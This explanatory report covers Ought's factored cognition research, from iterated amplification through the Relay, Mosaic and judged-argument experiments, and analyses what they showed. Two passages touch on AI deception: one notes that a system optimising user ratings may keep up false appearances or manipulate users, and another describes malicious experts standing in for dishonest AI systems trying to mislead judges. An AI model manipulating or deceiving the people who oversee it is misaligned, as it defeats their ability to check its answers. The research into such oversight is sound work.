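# Replacing human workers with language models in factored cognition research

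## The question the human experiments were meant to answer

Factored cognition means solving a hard cognitive task by dividing it into small, self-contained pieces and giving each piece to a worker who does not see the whole. The task could be explaining why a character in a long book acted as he did, comparing two products in detail, or writing a research paper. Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, studied the idea from 2018 to early 2020 in experiments where people worked under strict limits on time and text. It later replaced the participants with language models.

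Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the main page of the project, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer, which is enough to look up facts, do calculations and answer a question that needs a bit of research, but not enough to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. The person then gets up to 100 assistants, each as capable and motivated as the person, each with fifteen minutes of their own, and all so fast that their replies arrive immediately. Then each assistant gets 100 assistants too. This two-layer tree has 10,100 assistants, who together work about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody thinks about anything for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought asked what such a tree could do with more and more layers, and which tasks, if any, it still could not do.

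### A question split into a tree

A worked example in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts from a multiplication that few people can do in their heads. The worker who receives it asks three subquestions:

- What is 351 × 5019?
  - What is 300 × 5019? (1,505,700)
  - What is 50 × 5019? (250,950)
  - What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? (1,761,669)

The last subanswer is also the answer to the original question. Each subquestion goes to a different worker, who can answer it directly or split it again. For instance, the worker given 300 × 5019 might ask for 3 × 5019 and add two zeros to the end of the answer.

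The worker who splits a question is the decomposer, and the worker who answers a subquestion is the answerer. One worker can be both, as when the worker given 300 × 5019 splits it further. The context limit caps how much a worker may read for one piece of work. It can be set in minutes, characters or, for a language model, tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads text). Ought used both minutes and characters with its human participants. A person under such a cap is a bounded human. A subquestion is self-contained if the answerer can deal with it without knowing anything about the rest of the tree. "What is 50 × 5019?" is self-contained, but "Is the second step right?" is not, because the answerer doesn't know what the second step was.

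Time limits are hard to apply to human workers because they have to wait for subanswers. If the clock keeps running while a worker waits, the entire tree has to finish within the first worker's fifteen minutes. If it stops, the worker gains time to think, which greatly weakens the limit. Ought preferred to stop the clock and have a new worker take over the question each time a subanswer comes back. Anything the previous worker understood but did not write down is then lost. This is deliberately harsher than ordinary teamwork, so that all the thinking that contributes to the answer has to pass through the written record.

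A book is too long to paste into a subquestion under a small context limit, so the taxonomy lets workers refer to it with a pointer, a label that stands for a piece of data. A worker can pass the pointer on unopened or open it and read a few sentences. With pointers and subquestions together, the scheme is computationally universal, meaning it can in principle run any program a computer can run. The formal rules therefore allow a tree of workers to solve any problem a computer can solve, but people who each have a few minutes may not be able to work out the right program together or execute it without errors.

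### Why alignment researchers cared

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Much of it concerns training signals. To train a system on a task, someone or something has to show it good answers or score its answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks where no person can do either, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. Developers can instead train the system on something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. But a system that optimizes heavily for that measure may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Training a system to copy human experts carries less of this risk but limits the system to roughly what those experts can do.

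Iterated amplification, a method that Paul Christiano proposed, is supposed to get past human level without giving up the human source of the signal. It starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that at first answers at random. H receives a question, puts subquestions to several copies of X, reads the replies and composes an answer. H and the copies together form a composite system, written Amplify(H, X) in the formula below. Developers then train X to produce the composite system's answer directly, in one go, a step known as distillation. The improved X goes back to H as a better set of assistants, and the cycle repeats:

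$$X_{t+1} = \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, X_t))$$

In the first rounds, H ignores the useless replies and answers whatever is easy enough to answer alone. X learns those easy answers. H can then use them as subanswers to slightly harder questions, X learns the answers to those, and so on.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised end point of this process. A person answers a question with the help of copies of the same person, each of whom can consult further copies, with no bound on how many. Ought treats HCH as the limiting case of its own recursive scheme, where the budget of calls to workers never runs out. Nobody could run HCH, but it defines what the trained model is supposed to approximate, so researchers can ask whether HCH would be capable and trustworthy before anyone builds an approximation.

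The method is appealing for training because the data it needs is a record of many small decisions by H about which subquestion to ask next and how to combine the replies. Ought said that recording explicit actions in narrow contexts was the only concrete way it knew to turn deliberation into data for machine learning. Someone who works in fifteen-minute pieces produces four samples an hour, while ten years of work on a transit system produces one, and its consequences take years more to show.

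Short samples are only worth collecting if trees of short work can do what long work does. If some valuable kind of thinking cannot be divided, such as the feel for a subject that a researcher builds up over months, a system made from fifteen-minute pieces would perform worse than systems trained directly on results, and developers would have good reason to choose the latter. Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a 2018 summary of Christiano's scheme, lists the conditions that seem necessary for it to work. Distillation and amplification must both preserve alignment, and at least some people must be able to reach arbitrarily high capability by delegating to assistants about as intelligent as themselves, given unlimited time and memory. The summary names Ought as the group gathering evidence on amplification and on this last condition, which factored cognition research was meant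 to test. Showing that the condition holds would not have been enough to produce an aligned system. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, later wrote that factored cognition is a research question, and that anyone who wants aligned agents from it still needs an account of how to train them.

Christiano and colleagues gave reasons to expect that copies of X working together would outperform a single X. The copies do not have to collaborate efficiently, because X can learn from their combined answer even if ten of them do only 10 per cent better than one. They can also work one after another, and they have no office politics. Human organisations lack these advantages and still outperform individuals in many fields.

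The comparison with organisations is less reassuring because employees know what their firm is trying to do, spend years learning their jobs, and can speak up when they notice something nobody asked them about. A worker with fifteen minutes and one subquestion has none of these advantages. A 10 per cent gain in one round is enough to train on, but the gains could stall early, before the system matches what other methods produce.

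### Two claims that are easy to run together

In 2018 no model could take part in this kind of reasoning at a useful level, so researchers had to study it with people. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell made the general case for experiments in which people play the part of the machine learning system. They argued that problems on the human side of an alignment method may appear only in realistic discussion in natural language, and that research on those problems should not wait until models can hold such a discussion. They cited Ought's project as earlier work of this kind.

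Once models could hold such a discussion, "does factored cognition work?" came to cover two different claims:

- Claim (a): bounded humans can find and carry out decompositions of hard questions.
- Claim (b): a system of divided model calls performs well or is easy to inspect.

Both verbs in claim (a) matter, and "find" probably describes the harder task. Suppose the question is what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a person could split such a question without having read the whole document, looking up small parts as needed. But the person has to decide what to ask about after reading only a few pages, and a risk that is apparent only when page 12 and page 80 are read together may never occur to anyone.

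Good evidence for claim (a) would therefore be a tree of workers that answers questions correctly about as often as a single person who needs hours for each, and that improves as its budget grows. Each worker would have only minutes and would see the others' work only through the written questions and answers, and the workers would choose the splits themselves. Evidence against the claim would be practised workers with a generous budget who keep failing at questions that one uninterrupted person can answer, because context is lost and not because of clumsy software or inexperience. Neither a few failures by beginners nor success on a question so easy that one worker can answer most of it inside a single piece would be strong evidence.

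The experiments are a valid test only if the work on each subquestion is isolated from the rest. A person who writes out a whole tree alone remembers the other branches while working on each one, so the subquestions don't have to be self-contained. As of 2018, Ought had run only informal, single-user trials. It planned sessions with about five participants to learn how much harder decomposition becomes when participants are actually isolated.

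Claim (b) needs different evidence. Performance can be tested by comparing one model answering in a single call with the same model answering through many divided calls. If the divided version is more accurate at a cost someone would pay, that supports the claim, and if the single call does just as well, that counts against it. For inspection, Stuhlmüller set a useful standard when he wrote that Ought wanted reasoning to be legible, complete and causally responsible for its conclusions. A reader who checks the steps should catch errors that aren't visible in the final answer, and changing a step should change the result. If the answer stays the same whatever the written steps contain, those steps are not responsible for it.

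Evidence can support claim (b) without making claim (a) more or less likely. Ought's tutorial for programmers has a chapter also titled *Factored Cognition*, which defines a "recipe" as a program that describes how to break down a task. A programmer who writes a recipe can study the entire task beforehand, for days if necessary, and test the recipe on examples. If the recipe then works, someone who saw the whole task has found a good way to split it. That is a much weaker result than if people who each saw only a fragment had found one. A language model also replaces the people who answered the subquestions, and it may correctly answer one that would stump any person for an hour but fail on one that a child could answer. So the system's score, good or bad, neither confirms nor refutes claim (a).

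### The 2018 experiment with a scripted expert

The first published test of iterated amplification had no human participants. Christiano and colleagues replaced H with a hand-coded algorithm and trained X on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network and evaluating a variable defined through a chain of other variables.

The simplest of the five concerns a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of the numbers 1 to 64 to another number in the same range, no two to the same one. The question is where a number x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). The script splits the question by halving k:

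$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

To find σ⁵(x), the script asks X for σ²(x), asks X to apply σ twice more to the result, and then looks up the last application itself. Single applications are "primitive questions", which always get the correct answer immediately, so the script can compute squares and cubes without X. Once X has learned those, the script can use X to compute the fourth to seventh powers, and training continues in this way up to the 63rd power.

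To avoid consulting the script constantly, the researchers also trained a second model to imitate its decisions, and that model generated most of the training data. They compared the outcome with ordinary supervised learning, in which X sees the correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question, even though the only correct answers to hard questions that X saw were ones the process itself had assembled. It also needed far less from the expert, taking between 6,000 calls to the script (for the chained variables) and 24,000 (for shortest paths), while supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. The researchers expect realistic tasks to require many more calls.

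This is decent evidence about the training method. X was learning from a target that moved as X improved, with no outside measure of success. The process could easily have gone in circles or collapsed, but it didn't.

The experiment has no bearing on claim (a). The paper states that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The researchers chose problems with a known decomposition and wrote it into the script, so nobody had to find it, and a program that makes no errors in interpreting questions carried it out. Failed training would not have been evidence against bounded humans either. The experiment also does not test claim (b) as this report uses it, because the finished X answers in one pass and training discards the tree, leaving no divided steps to inspect.

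An appendix to the paper sketches how a realistic question, which of two public transit designs is better, could be divided into questions about usefulness, cost and risks, and then into matters such as waiting times, maintenance and disruption from construction. The sketch is sensible, but its authors could see the whole problem when they wrote it, and the paper reports no attempt to have anyone answer the subquestions.

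## People with ten minutes or ninety seconds: Relay and Mosaic, 2018

In the second half of 2018, Ought began testing decomposition on groups of people, using two web apps. In Relay, people took ten-minute turns on one programming problem, each handing their notes and code to the next person. In Mosaic, they worked on a tree of questions, usually in 90-second sessions, seeing one question at a time. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), the two apps together took about 100 hours of participants' time, split evenly. The two-layer tree in Ought's thought experiment would take 25 times as many hours.

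Both apps tested what Ought later called factored generation, in which workers produce an answer by dividing up the task. Ought described the experiments as exploratory. It wanted to improve its software, strategies and choice of questions, and did not yet expect substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

### Relay: ten minutes, then the next player

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei, suggested the relay game in 2017. In his version, the first player receives a programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email the second player will get. The first player could simply think of three approaches and leave a list of tasks: look into approach A and write up how promising it is, do the same for B and C, then read the three write-ups and pursue the best. If the list runs out and nobody knows how to continue, the next player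 summarises what went wrong and starts again.

Shlegeris expected the slowdown to depend on the job. He guessed that he could build the front end of a web app in ten-minute pieces with less than a twofold slowdown, because each step follows fairly obviously from the last. He thought a good translation of a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French, without translation tools, was probably out of reach however many copies of him took part. (He admitted that this was an unfair example, since it would take him a long time anyway.)

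Ben Goldhaber built the app and ran the experiment from September to November 2018. Players shared a Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually need a program to solve. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The site checks answers automatically, so it was clear whether a team had succeeded. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem.

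Ought enforced only the time limit in Relay because it wanted to see which strategies people would invent when the software did not impose a tree. Players could read everything that earlier players had left, if ten minutes was enough to read it, and they did not have to write self-contained subquestions.

In the final count, 103 programmers started 40 problems, worked for about 48 hours and solved four. The interim figures in the December update were 98 users, about 47 hours, 281 attempts and the same four solutions.

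The success rate of four in 40 is weak evidence about what the players could have done with more time, because most of the problems got very little work. The interim figures average seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed alone. Fifteen of the 40 problems had fewer than five turns. Any method with noticeable overhead would have left most of the problems unfinished.

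In one chain, three players built on each other's work and solved a problem called Prize Strings within half an hour, about as fast as someone working alone. On A Scoop of Blancmange, players made 13 attempts, but their final answer was off by 0.00000001, which counts as unsolved. Seven people made significant progress on Empty Chairs but didn't finish it.

The longest chain had 41 players, who could have spent almost seven hours between them on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. A step number is one in which neighbouring digits always differ by one, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program used true-or-false flags to record which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to false. The program would therefore miss the 9 in a number like 9876543210, where it appears only at the start, and leave that number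 out of the count. The players made substantial progress on the rest of the problem, but the bug was still there at the last turn and is probably part of why the chain failed.

Forty-one people could easily miss this bug when each had only ten minutes. Each player had to learn the problem, then the approach, then the code before looking for mistakes, so 41 short searches were not equivalent to one long one. Someone who has spent three hours on a program knows what each part is for and can suspect the right line when the result looks wrong. This kind of failure would count against claim (a) if it kept happening to practised players, because the difficulty came from lost context. One chain can't establish that, especially since a few test cases with known answers might have exposed the bug.

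A player later described the same problem. In some games, the player could understand the puzzle and the current solution quickly enough to add something. In others, the player opened a ten-page document listing everything previous players had tried, with no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the entire ten minutes reading. The player made the most progress when someone had left a specific task. On one problem about primes, the task was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which takes about ten minutes and doesn't require understanding the full problem.

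The primality test is a good example of a self-contained subquestion that a player found under the time limit. But the player also noted that such subquestions were not always available. Finding a bug, for instance, often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

Players developed some habits to deal with this, such as using square brackets and strikethrough to mark which notes a newcomer should read and which to ignore. Ought identified three strategies that seemed helpful: spending part of a turn simplifying things for the next player, writing tests for subproblems, and keeping a list of tasks that marked good next steps. Ought did not think it had yet learned anything substantial about which ways of dividing work were most promising.

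Several things besides decomposition could explain the failures. Skill at Project Euler problems varies a lot, and Ought acknowledged that some players could not have solved these problems alone even with unlimited time. A chain with several such players may fail for that reason alone. Players also had to learn to focus on improving the next person's position instead of pushing the solution as far as possible. Ought found that this usually took several attempts, but most of the 103 players worked on only a few problems. It is also hard to know how far to trust code written by strangers. Ought responded by moving to small regular teams, but later decided not to continue with Relay.

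Goldhaber also had no control group of similarly skilled players working alone on matched problems, so the experiment could not measure how much slower the relay was. At most, the results suggest that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone.

### Mosaic: ninety seconds on one question

Mosaic was closer to the scheme Ought had described in its taxonomy. Each participant saw a workspace, which was a screen for a single question. They could answer the question or ask subquestions, which went to other workspaces. Text a participant put in square brackets became a pointer.

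Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) proposed that a human manager could hand out the work. The manager's job turned out to be harder than expected, so Zak Miller, a web developer, built an automatic scheduler. It prevented two people from working on the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly over the top-level questions, and made sure subquestions were finished before the questions that depended on them.

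Miller also added two ways to keep the pieces small. A time budget gives each workspace a fixed amount of time, which runs down while someone works there. A participant who asks a subquestion can pass part of the budget to it. A character limit, which Ought called a bandwidth constraint, caps the text that can enter and leave a workspace.

Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online over about two months, with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar organisations. Together, the participants spent about 50 hours, including time discussing strategy. They answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, in all but one session. Every session except the latest had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

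In the second session, the group worked on five SAT questions, which produced five trees. Participants saw one workspace at a time and met in a chat to discuss strategy and problems with the app. Over the weeks they built a shared document of decomposition strategies and proposed norms. They had not settled whether a participant should use all the time given to a branch or return what they couldn't use well. That choice affects how much time everyone else has, but participants did not yet consistently agree on the norms and follow them.

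The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought attributed this to the one-hour limit and thought the participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more total time.

SAT questions are a fairly easy test of claim (a). They are too long for one 90-second piece, so participants had to divide them. But they are multiple choice, so an obvious first split is to check each option against the passage. Someone looking for the largest risks in a long design document has no list of options to start from. Participants also knew what kind of test they were working on and had several weeks to adapt their strategies to it.

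The isolation was probably incomplete as well. One to two hours of work on a question makes 40 to 80 pieces of 90 seconds each. In a group of eight, each person could have handled five to ten pieces of the same tree, and the scheduling rules that Ought described would not have prevented this. Participants could have remembered a paragraph they had read ten minutes earlier, even if the app hid the other branches. Some of the success in Mosaic may therefore have depended on memory that the scheme is supposed to exclude.

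### The overhead, and oracles as a way round it

Ought estimated that reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when participants divided them. If the short and long ends of the two ranges correspond, the divided version took roughly twelve times as long. The ranges allow anything from 6 to 24 times, and the ratio could be higher because one to two hours is a minimum.

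Ought did not specify whether the one to two hours were elapsed time or everyone's combined work. In the second session, 7 to 10 people had an hour for five questions, so each question could receive at most 1.4 to 2 hours of work. If the estimate refers to combined work, the session allowed barely enough time, which fits the small number of solutions. If it refers to elapsed time, the group needed more like 17 to 24 times as much labour as one person.

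The comparison also combines the time added by dividing a question with the time added by isolating the people who work on the parts. Ought had particularly wanted to learn about the effect of isolation, but the twelvefold figure compares the group with a person who simply reads the passage and answers. We can't tell from it how much of the extra time one person would also have needed to write out the whole tree alone.

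A factor of twelve would be tolerable for answers that no individual could produce, and software might reduce it. Whether the factor stays at twelve as questions get harder matters more. It could shrink, because the fixed time spent reading a workspace matters less in a large job, or grow, because a larger tree has more places where context can go missing. The 2018 sessions covered questions of only one size, so they aren't evidence either way. Even at a constant factor of twelve, a question that takes one person ten hours would need 120 hours of divided work, more than Relay and Mosaic used together. Ought was far from being able to test people on the kind of question that would provide good evidence for claim (a).

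Its remedy was to add oracles, participants with full background information and an unlimited budget. Suppose a tree contains the subquestion "Which of these two dates is earlier?". Everyone agrees that people can answer this piece by piece, so watching them do it would waste time. An oracle answers it at once, and the ordinary participants work on branches where decomposition might fail.

Oracles, who answer some of the subquestions with no context limit, make it practical to test larger questions, but they weaken the evidence from a success. Someone has to decide in advance which branches are easy to divide, and a mistake there removes the difficulty that the experiment was meant to test. An oracle who has read the whole passage may also show better judgment than a tree of bounded workers would. A correct top-level answer therefore shows that participants can do their part when oracles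 supply some of the subanswers, but it doesn't establish that the entire tree would work without oracles. A failure is easier to interpret, since the participants failed even with this help.

### Why Ought came to prefer limits on text

The 90-second limit forced people to divide the work, but it also made them rush, and Ought worried that this "frantic action" made the problem harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting text, for instance to 400 characters (about 70 words) into and out of each workspace.

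The argument for the change is that a short time limit restricts both how much a participant can find out and how carefully they can think about it. When a participant with 90 seconds writes a bad subquestion, researchers can't tell whether the participant lacked context or time to phrase it properly. With 400 characters and no time limit, the participant can reread the question, consider several ways to split it and check the wording, but still can't read the whole passage. Mistakes are then more likely to come from missing context, which is what the experiments were supposed to study.

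Limiting text instead of time also has drawbacks. A worker who may read only 70 words but can think about them all afternoon is limited in a different way from one who has fifteen minutes, and produces far fewer training samples. Such workers' success would show that people can manage with little context, but not necessarily with little time. In practice, workers may not need an afternoon to think about 70 words, although deciding how to split a hard question could take much longer than reading it. Ought continued to limit text in its next experiments, where judges could read at most 650 characters.

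### Neither easy nor hard

Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions about factored cognition itself, but in December 2018 it tentatively said that the method seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with some more practice and more total time per question. It added that they had needed practice on this specific type of problem to get that far, and that the experiments had probably not yet reached the hard core of factored cognition.

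The caution seems right, but the seven sessions did not test the confident forecast about SAT questions. The participants solved too few questions to show that people working within such limits can break down even moderately hard ones, but their failures don't show that it can't be done, because they had so little time and practice. Researchers later disagreed about what Ought's work with people had shown, and the 2018 results are too limited to settle the question.

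Size remained a problem as Ought ran more sessions. *What we do and why* (2019) reported that dividing tasks "of any interesting complexity" takes extremely large trees. Oracles could answer for whole branches, but then someone had to choose which branches to expand. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a place where decomposition fails. This setup, with experts as the oracles, is close to one in which people judge experts' answers. Ought switched to experiments with such judges in March 2019.

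## People who saw one step of an argument: factored evaluation, 2019–2020

In factored evaluation, workers split up the work of judging an answer that someone else produced. If the task is to list all the nouns in a sentence, a participant in factored generation has to produce the list, while a participant in factored evaluation only has to choose the better of two candidate answers, say "dog" and "cat".

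Besides the size of the trees, Ought gave three other reasons for the change in March 2019. Experts and some machine learning systems can already answer many questions well, so rebuilding their answers from small pieces would be wasteful if all that is missing is a way to check them. Checking is also often easier than answering. For example, checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. Finally, factored generation produces examples of good behaviour for a model to copy, but if the model can't copy them exactly, the examples don't show developers which of two imperfect attempts is better. Factored evaluation judges the attempts, and developers can use those judgments as a reward.

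The change also gave bounded workers a smaller job. Experts who have read everything supply the answers and the evidence, and the workers decide what to believe. That might be enough for alignment, because the experts stand in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors and may not be honest.

### Two experts and 650 characters

Ought's 2019 game used album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. A judge receives a question, such as what the reviewer thinks of the album, but may read at most 650 characters (about 110 words) and so never sees the whole review. Two experts who have read all of it each offer an answer. One expert is honest, and the other is malicious and tries to get the judge to accept a wrong but plausible answer. The judge has to work out which answer is honest.

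The judge can ask up to six follow-up questions. The experts' two answers to each one start a new game with a different judge, who can also ask questions. A branch ends when a judge chooses without asking anything. Neither expert can lie about what the review says or where a quote appears in it, so the judges have one reliable kind of evidence.

For instance, the honest expert might answer that the reviewer is disappointed, and the malicious expert that the reviewer is impressed. The judge could ask for the reviewer's most serious complaint. If the malicious expert offers a mild remark about the album's length and the honest expert offers a sentence calling the songs lifeless, the second judge can probably choose between them without reading anything else. The choice is harder when the reviewer is being ironic, or when the overall opinion depends on the balance of praise and criticism across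 the review.

Ought wanted judges to pick the honest answer consistently, no matter how capable the malicious expert was. People playing the malicious expert may not find the most deceptive strategy, so a judge who isn't fooled by them might still be fooled by a more capable system. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, explained in the Alignment Newsletter that Ought tried to compensate by giving malicious experts many advantages over the honest ones.

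Judges also had to choose their own questions after reading very little, so the game was a fairly direct test of the harder part of claim (a), finding a decomposition. They had more help than Mosaic participants, though, because they could ask an expert where to look.

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined 150-plus hours a week on the experiments. This was more labour in one week than Relay and Mosaic had taken in total. Ought's earlier participants had been volunteers who knew the research background, and Stuhlmüller had planned to bring in contractors so that experiments could be longer and more frequent.

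Even at this scale, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as more people tried to win, and participants did invent some. One was to split each expert's answer into separate claims and demand evidence for each. Another was to ask the experts for probabilities, including how likely each part of an answer was to mislead. Paul Christiano and William Saunders, who worked at Ought, suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use, and then following it. But many of the participants' strategies depended on the rules of this game or on features of Pitchfork reviews, and Ought considered none of them sufficient alone.

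Dozens of people had feedback, practice and a reason to win, but they did not find general ways of dividing questions, which is some evidence against claim (a). The evidence is limited because they worked on strategy only occasionally, and Ought was still changing the experiments from week to week. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, had to concentrate on strategies, and it gave the job to its own staff. That was sensible if the aim was a working method, but staff can study the problem for weeks, so a strategy they devise is not one that bounded workers found.

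Skilled participants also sometimes made careless mistakes, such as misreading a question or picking the wrong answer by accident, and one mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought started looking into ensembling, in which several people do the same task and then vote. This multiplies the labor in the tree by the number of people per task, and it only helps if they tend to make different mistakes.

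The trees also remained too large. If every judge asks all six questions, the first game leads to six more, then 36, then 216. In one extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions for more than two months without settling the top-level question. Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore a single path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. Games could then finish, but the result depended on the experts choosing a path that exposed the real disagreement.

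Shah saw distinct progress since Ought's previous update but thought the experiments were too exploratory for any big conclusions. He took the difficulty of finding strategies as a sign that training the people who supervise AI systems was particularly important. He hoped Ought's next update would allow firmer conclusions.

### Claim trees about film reviews

One strategy from 2019 was to have experts write out a complete argument in a standard format before anyone judged it. Ought's next published experiment, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), used such arguments, so judges no longer had to think of questions. It tested whether people who each saw one step could tell true claims about film reviews from false ones.

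An expert read an entire review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to consider the claim either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, and this served as the correct answer. The same expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, with subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotes. Ought called the result a claim tree and made three versions of each:

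- Depth 0 has only the main claim.
- Depth 1 adds quotes that support the main claim and quotes that rebut it.
- Depth 2 puts subclaims between the main claim and the quotes, with rebuttals at each step.

At depth 2, some judges saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and estimated how likely it was to be true. No judge read the review. The experiment differs from AI safety via debate, a proposal where two AI systems argue before a human judge, because the judge in a debate usually sees all of it before choosing a winner.

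Ought built 51 trees and analyzed only the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. The main claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Participants made 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

Ought combined the judgments in two stages. It first reduced the judgments of each step to a single number by taking a chosen percentile. For example, if four judges say 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. The step passed if this number was above a chosen threshold. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, counting the tree as true only if every step passed.

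The weakest-link rule makes it easy to lose true claims. Suppose a true claim rests on four sound steps, about the average for a depth-2 tree, and each step passes with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that the claim survives is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

With four steps, each judged correctly nine times out of ten, the procedure would reject about a third of true claims. But one failed step is also enough to reject a false claim. If one of the four steps is unsound and passes half the time, the procedure would accept the false claim with probability 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36 per cent. The rule suited Ought, which cared most about not accepting false claims.

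The problem gets much worse in deeper trees. Ought wanted eventually to show that a depth-5 tree could reliably settle more claims than a depth-2 tree. With three subclaims under every claim, a depth-5 tree has 121 steps. Each sound step would need about a 0.999 probability of passing for a true claim to survive 90 per cent of the time. Judges would have to become far more reliable, or Ought would need a way of combining the steps that tolerated some mistakes.

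### How well the judges did

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are actually true, recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepts, and accuracy is the share of all claims it classifies correctly. For each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 per cent:

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
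|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees, although Ought described the analysis as restricted to 49.)

Judges at depth 0 had no evidence and could only guess. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When they had to choose, they were right on 20 of 51 claims, while calling every claim false would have been right about half the time. Precision at this depth was perfect, but judges accepted only two claims.

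Judges who saw evidence did better. At depth 2, the procedure accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. People could therefore distinguish some good arguments from bad ones even though each person read only a few hundred characters of a review that could be up to 5,000 characters long, and nobody judged the whole argument.

But Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave much worse results at depth 2:

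| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the last setting, accuracy is only slightly better than calling every claim false. Ought found that few settings across the whole range had high precision and accuracy. The same search on depth-0 judgments, which were made without evidence, reached a recall of only 0.08. This is a rough check, but it suggests that fitting probably doesn't explain the entire improvement. Still, 0.69 likely overstates how well the same settings would do on new reviews.

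The best settings also scored each step by the 1st percentile of its judgments, which, with seven or eight judgments per step, is almost the same as the lowest one. A single sceptical judge could therefore make a step fail, and the whole tree with it. This worked because judges were generally too trusting. On most steps their average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false. But Ought did not keep the number of judges constant, and a step with 12 judges is more likely to include a very sceptical one than a step with four, so some trees may have failed partly because more people judged them.

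Judges who saw the same evidence disagreed widely about the same step, so ensembling did not produce the stability Ought had hoped for. Ought had expected that using several judges would smooth out occasional errors.

The experiment also did not show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. The procedure classified 34 of 49 trees correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1. Some depth-2 judges also had more to read, with up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, compared with 200 of each kind of quote at depth 1, although part of the extra text was a template with no new information. If the true difference in accuracy is as small as the observed one, detecting it reliably would take around 1,600 trees at each depth, by a standard calculation for two separate samples. At Ought's rate of judgments per tree, the depth-2 trees alone would require about 50,000 judgments.

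That gap matters because factored cognition depends on larger trees doing what smaller ones can't, and a success at depth 1 means only that a person can check a claim against well-chosen quotes.

### Errors that more judges would not fix

Ought examined the mistakes under the setting with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It counted nine false claims accepted and 12 true ones rejected. (The accuracy of 0.59 for this setting implies eight accepted, so one tree probably changed sides between the two counts.)

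One false claim was, in simplified form, that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of them was a college graduate, but the clues were spread over the review and no short quote contained enough of them. Ought described the pattern in terms of probabilities, where S is the false claim, q the quote and t the full text:

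$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6, \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

A judge who sees only q reasonably believes the claim, but someone who has read t does not. The expert writing the rebuttal knows what is wrong but can't explain it, because rebuttals have to be quotes of about 200 characters. Ought proposed letting rebuttals make claims, with supporting quotes, but had not tested this.

In another tree, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism, its charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Each seemed relevant, but none showed that the reviewer was glad about the political statement. The reviewer instead liked the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and quoting the review could not reveal it.

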